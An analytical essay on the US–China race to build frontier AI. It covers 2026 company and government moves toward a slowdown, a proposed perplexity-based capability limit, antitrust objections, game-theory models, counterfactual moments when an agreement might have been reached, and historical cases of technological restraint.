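Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January are likely to take up much of their time. AI and chip controls are among the harder subjects, and a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* thought both sides preferred to begin with easier ones such as farm trade, partly because success there could build trust.

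### The companies change their position

While governments were arranging talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving up promises to hold back on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if it could not make its next models safe enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to stop while its competitors went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Two months later, OpenAI issued new principles that omitted its earlier promise to step aside for a careful rival.

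As in the trust game, a company that expects its rivals to race has good reason to give up such a promise. It may still want a promise that binds everyone.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than the 2023 call for a pause, but perhaps more practical, since much of the equipment for verifying a slowdown doesn't exist yet.

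Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. The Trump administration rejected it, stressing that the United States was in a fierce race with China. China's foreign ministry also rejected it and warned against spreading panic. Many people would have predicted the reverse, because executives are usually blamed for the race.

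In November Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Of the proposals since 2023, this one is the clearest about who would be bound and who would check. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see unreleased models, which no public benchmark can measure. But an American law couldn't bind Chinese developers. If American models are six to eight months ahead on difficult work, a wait of two to three months could use up a large part of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the new model's help and Chinese developers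 would have fewer new American models to learn from. A company that waited several times in a row would risk losing more of its lead.

### A number to limit

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

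A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This is closely related to the loss in the scaling laws. If a model has an average loss of L per word, measured with natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely words. If the loss falls by 5%, to 1.9, perplexity falls to about 6.7. Perplexity is useful because it falls smoothly as models improve, whereas scores on an ordinary test stop rising once a model gets nearly everything right.

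Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but he thought perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

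Kaplan's objections seem right. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people, though those models could do very few people's jobs. A limit defined by perplexity could therefore have much the same weakness as SALT I, which let both sides add warheads to each missile. Still, the exchange was more concrete than most of what governments had said to each other, because one company proposed a number and a competitor published its results.

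### Two objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. The charge is partly fair. Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor could, and a rule that slows everyone down also protects whoever is ahead. But the plan is aimed at developers of frontier AI, so most small companies would not have to follow it. It would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to request. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the plan might or might not make AI safer.

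The other objection is legal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The lawsuit is only an accusation, but competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to supply less, and a coordinated slowdown could look very much like that.

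Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought they could begin without one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but favoured guidance from regulators. The antitrust problem would largely disappear if the government required the slowdown, as Amodei's proposed law would, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

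### Why talk is weak evidence

Executives who say they would slow down if everyone else did sound like players in a trust game, but such statements may prove nothing, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. With the trust-game payoffs used earlier, a side that has already decided to race gets 2 if the other side races and 2.5 if the other side holds back. It therefore gains by persuading the other side to hold back, so a side would praise restraint whether or not it intended to hold back itself.

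Continued racing doesn't prove bad faith, because a company or government that would stop if its rivals did has to keep going until they agree. The United States began to deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, during the SALT talks with the Soviet Union, and the two countries still signed a treaty two years later.

Better evidence that a government is serious would be an action it would take only if it were, such as letting a rival or a neutral inspector see something valuable. Neither government has done this. Their agreements so far would require almost no restraint even from a government determined to race, and both have explicitly refused to slow down. The United States has also kept trying to hold China back. The governments are therefore mostly talking while they continue to race, although the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if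 officials respond when it is used.

The companies are harder to judge. OpenAI has dropped its promise to step aside for a rival, and Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a narrower one. But Amodei has asked for a law with inspectors and penalties that would apply to Anthropic too, and he would look foolish opposing it if Congress took it up. Democrats, who won both houses in November, can test that from January by taking up such a law.

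## Whether an earlier agreement could have prevented the race

The 2026 calls to slow down came after companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to frontier AI. An earlier agreement would have had fewer of these commitments to undo, but it probably could not have prevented the race. At best, it might have slowed the race or made it safer.

Preventing the race would mean the United States, China and their leading companies never competed to build the most capable AI. Slowing it would mean they still competed, but a year or more later. Making it safer would not change its pace, but would stop competitors from skipping tests or mistaking each other's accidents for attacks.

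### How to judge a what-if

It is hard to show that an imagined better past was ever possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives rules for doing this more carefully. A good counterfactual changes as little of real history as possible. For example, it is easy to imagine Archduke Franz Ferdinand surviving in 1914, because the plot to kill him nearly failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required so many other changes that nobody can say what would have followed. The best candidates are choices that leaders came close to making. If leaders rejected an option because they would have lost more than they gained, they would probably have rejected it again.

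Levy applies the same rule to games. An equilibrium is an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. If a game has several equilibria, switching from one to another counts as a small change. In a trust game, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so two states that raced could have held back if each had expected the other to do so. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, racing is the only equilibrium, so restraint would have been a much larger change.

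Long chains of events are also less likely than they seem. If an agreement needed five things to go right and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five going right was only 17%.

Finally, even if an earlier agreement had prevented the race at first, something else might have started it later. An attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often cited as a cause of US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another one always comes along.

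### 2015 to 2017: before the transformer

Suppose that in early 2017 the researchers behind the Asilomar principles had persuaded the US and Chinese governments to cap the compute used to train any one model. Google's larger transformer of that year took about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 later took more than 10,000 times as many. A cap of 100 times Google's figure would have inconvenienced almost nobody in 2017 but would have ruled out GPT-3.

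But nobody knew this was the number to limit, since even Baidu's early work on scaling came out only that December. Google had trained its model on a single machine, which no inspector would have thought worth counting. Few officials believed AI was dangerous in the relevant way. The idea of a limit had hardly occurred to anyone, so it wasn't an option that leaders narrowly rejected, and it fails Levy's test.

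Researchers might have restrained themselves without a treaty. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, concludes that scientists have the most influence over a technology when it is young. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

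A taboo on AGI would have been harder to keep. Companies already used neural networks for translation and speech recognition, so researchers would have had to give up the goal while continuing to improve the methods that led to it. They might have made the field more cautious, but they probably could not have stopped China's State Council from announcing its AI plan in 2017.

### 2020: after GPT-3

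In 2020 an agreement would have needed only a few companies, and it was closer to what people actually considered. At the October meeting about GPT-3, most participants agreed that the leading developers should use their head start to set norms. The smallest change to what happened would have been for the heads of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind to agree in autumn 2020 not to train much larger models until they had settled on safety tests.

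Such a pact could well have slowed the race. Cottier thought that secrecy at OpenAI alone would have caused a delay of about six months. A pact that included the two most likely followers might have meant a year or more, though this is a guess because nobody has estimated it. But the pact wouldn't have bound Meta or any Chinese developer, and one of those, Inspur, announced a comparable model the following year.

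People who took AI more seriously did not necessarily want less of it. According to Transformer, researchers who were alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which became one of its main competitors. In 2021, the US national commission on AI responded to the technology's progress by recommending, among other measures, that the Pentagon increase its AI spending fivefold.

### Late 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and the chip controls

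OpenAI could easily have kept ChatGPT private a while longer, as Google had done with LaMDA. But several companies had similar models by then, and one of them would probably have released a popular chatbot before long.

A more important change would have been an American offer to relax the new chip controls if both countries limited their largest training runs. Conditions for an agreement had improved in several ways. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Inspectors could have counted advanced chips, and Chinese models were far enough behind that the United States would have had time to respond to cheating.

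The Biden administration had little interest in such a trade, though. It wanted as large a lead as possible, and a deal would have meant giving up part of an advantage it had just taken steps to protect. The United States had been in much the same position in 1946. China could have made the offer instead, but it did not. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China is well placed to propose that both slow down.

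Levy warns against assumptions that can't both hold. His example is an economic historian who supposed that cars would have developed early in an America without railways, although people with the technology for cars could also have built railways. The same problem can arise in arguing that chips would have made a treaty enforceable and that China would have been willing to sign one without the chip controls. Enforcing a treaty through the chip supply would have meant restricting China's chips, which is what China objected to. The two assumptions are compatible only if the United States had accepted the same limits and inspections.

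Leaving out the controls may not have made much difference either. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a $47.5 billion fund for China's chip industry, announced in May 2024, as part of China's retaliation. But that fund was the third of its kind in a decade, so the effort began before the controls.

Making the race safer was more realistic than preventing it. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents. That agreement didn't depend on any technology invented after 2023, so they could have made it three years earlier if they had wanted to.

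### Early 2025: DeepSeek and a new president

The obvious small change is a different winner of the 2024 election. Levy discusses a similar claim, that the United States would not have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had become president. A few more votes in Florida would have elected Gore, but it is much harder to know whether he would have avoided the war. Likewise, Kamala Harris could have won in 2024, but she would have inherited a policy of keeping China from reaching AGI first, which the government adopted while she was vice president.

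A change of mind by Trump is a more plausible way that the United States and China could have reached an agreement, but it wasn't a near miss either, because his new administration would not even sign the Paris AI summit statement. Still, Goldstein and Salib soon argued that DeepSeek's R1 was a reason to cooperate. The two countries were also closer to equal than before, which Zaidi and Dafoe think might have helped the 1946 negotiations over nuclear weapons.

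By early 2025, an agreement could have interrupted the race but not prevented it. Nobody could yet verify what data centres were computing, so a deal would have had to start with chip counts, shared tests and a channel for communicating about incidents.

### Why acting early was so hard

Set against the conditions drawn from earlier arms control, the four moments look like this:

| | 2015–2017 | 2020 | 2022–2023 | Early 2025 |
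|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Unclear, because small teams could do leading work | A few companies, then China's | Two governments and about a dozen developers | Two governments and a growing number of developers |
| Shared sense of danger | Almost none | Little | Considerable, but governments disagreed on what to do | Weak in Washington |
| Something to count | Very little | Large training clusters | Advanced chips | Advanced chips, but many more of them |
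| Inspection that exposes little | No design for one | No design for one | Chip counts only | Chip counts only |
| Time to respond to cheating | Years | More than a year | About a year | Several months |
| Most an agreement could plausibly have done | More cautious research | Some delay | Shared tests and a warning channel | The same, later |

Agreement was easiest when few people were competing, but that was also when the fewest people believed in the danger and there was the least to count when checking compliance. GPT-3 and ChatGPT persuaded people that AI might be dangerous by showing what it could do, but investors and generals saw the same demonstrations, so evidence of the danger tended to create new competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that cooperation is realistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. But those nations were likely to understand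 the risks only after they had strong reasons to race.

An accident could have shown the danger of AI without also showing its benefits. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. No AI accident before 2025 had a comparable effect.

### The case that the race was unavoidable

AI was useful long before it was dangerous, and companies could keep much of the profit. Google would have defended its search business against OpenAI regardless of any treaty between the United States and China. A treaty could have limited the size of the models either company trained, because governments can turn treaty limits into domestic law. But the companies would still have competed for customers, and each would have had a reason to press for a higher limit.

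*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that countries agreed to phase out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. AI is harder to observe, spreads more easily, changes faster and has uses in nearly every industry. Private companies also dominate it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles.

The United States and China were also becoming rivals for other reasons. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) examined whether different American policies would have changed this. They interviewed 15 experts, sorted American opinion on China into four schools and estimated what each school would predict about five possible futures. They then repeated the estimates, changing one past event at a time. When they assumed that the United States had pressed Taiwan harder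 to prepare its defences, the most worried school's estimate of the chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years fell from 39% to 32%. Removing the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan by only three percentage points. They found it hard to identify any plausible American policy from the previous 30 years that would have changed the relationship much.

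In this pilot study, the researchers estimated the experts' probabilities themselves. The study measures how much people's opinions would have changed, which may differ from how much events would have changed. It also tested only four changes, none of which concerned AI or the trade war that Trump started. Rivalry doesn't rule out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I during the Cold War.

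The study's warning about bias may be more useful. People who imagine a different past tend to undo whatever they already considered a mistake. Critics of the chip controls will be tempted to think the race began with the controls, and critics of Chinese industrial policy will be tempted to think it began with the 2017 plan.

### The case that it was avoidable

For several years, only a handful of companies could build a frontier model, and nearly all of them depended on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. This concentration made AI easier to limit than most technologies. Governments could therefore have enforced an agreement, but they may not have wanted one.

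Talk of a race may be part of the reason governments didn't reach an agreement earlier. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Werner argues that appealing to the rivalry was almost the only way companies found to win support from both parties for public spending on AI. Chinese leaders could hear this talk too, which gave them a reason to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how the same talk weakens diplomacy, since all governments praise responsible AI and then postpone or dilute any rule that would bind them.

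Less alarming language would have been a small change that might have made an agreement easier to reach in 2023 or 2025. But it would have done little to reduce the competition between OpenAI and Google, which did not depend on China.

Another argument is that the race may have been a mistake that better information alone might have stopped. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares developers to cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses without knowing whether they contain treasure or soldiers.

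Grace's earlier essay puts numbers on this. Two sides each own 10 units of goods. Building a weapon costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. If any building also brings a chance p of destroying both sides' goods, then building alone is worth

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side, so it can last if p is above 45%. Below that, each side would rather build even if it is certain the other won't. The surveyed researchers' estimate of 5 to 10% is far below 45%, which suggests that better information about the odds would not have been enough to stop the race.

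But this version treats extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. At a 10% risk, mutual restraint becomes stable if extinction is more than eight times as bad as that, and many people would say it is. A leader who thought so still had reason to hold back only if they expected the other side to do the same, because in Grace's game building is the better response to a rival that is building unless the risk is above 90%.

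### Whether technologies that people held back resemble AI

People have turned down valuable technologies before, though those who call the race inevitable often assume that nobody ever does. Grace lists many examples. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they had agreed on rules. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and countries didn't need an explicit agreement to hold back. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the Chinese authorities imprisoned him.

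Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts studied three cases in more detail:

| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and activists, which stopped even small experiments |
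| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | National bans, and safety rules that raised American building costs tenfold |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | At least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

These figures, most of them from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, are rough and refer to society as a whole. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Most of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air for everyone, which no power company could charge for, and a vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month sooner. An AI company, by contrast, can sell its product the day it is ready. The trillions from geoengineering also lie mostly in the future, so few governments have yet been much tempted to try it.

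AI Impacts sees other differences between nuclear power and AI. An inspector can recognise a nuclear power station while it is still being built, but may not be able to tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine. Restraint in nuclear power also varied by country, as Italy banned it while France embraced it. Uneven restraint is tolerable when two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, but it would not be enough if a single AI system could endanger everyone.

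Genetic modification of people is perhaps the closest parallel, because countries avoid it even though it might make them more competitive. But any advantage would take a generation to appear, and many people find the idea repugnant. AI brings advantages within months, and more than a billion people use it.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, draws on a wider survey that he has said includes about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. They range from radiological "death dust" to a Soviet version of the internet. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. This is a fair correction, but some of the cases are weak evidence of restraint. Electric cars, for instance, lost to petrol cars a century ago at least partly because their batteries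 were poor.

Maas is also cautious about AI. Unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. But AI has been profitable at many stages and has had many developers.

States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. If AI had followed that pattern, early restraint would have reduced the number of countries and companies in the race without removing the two main rivals.
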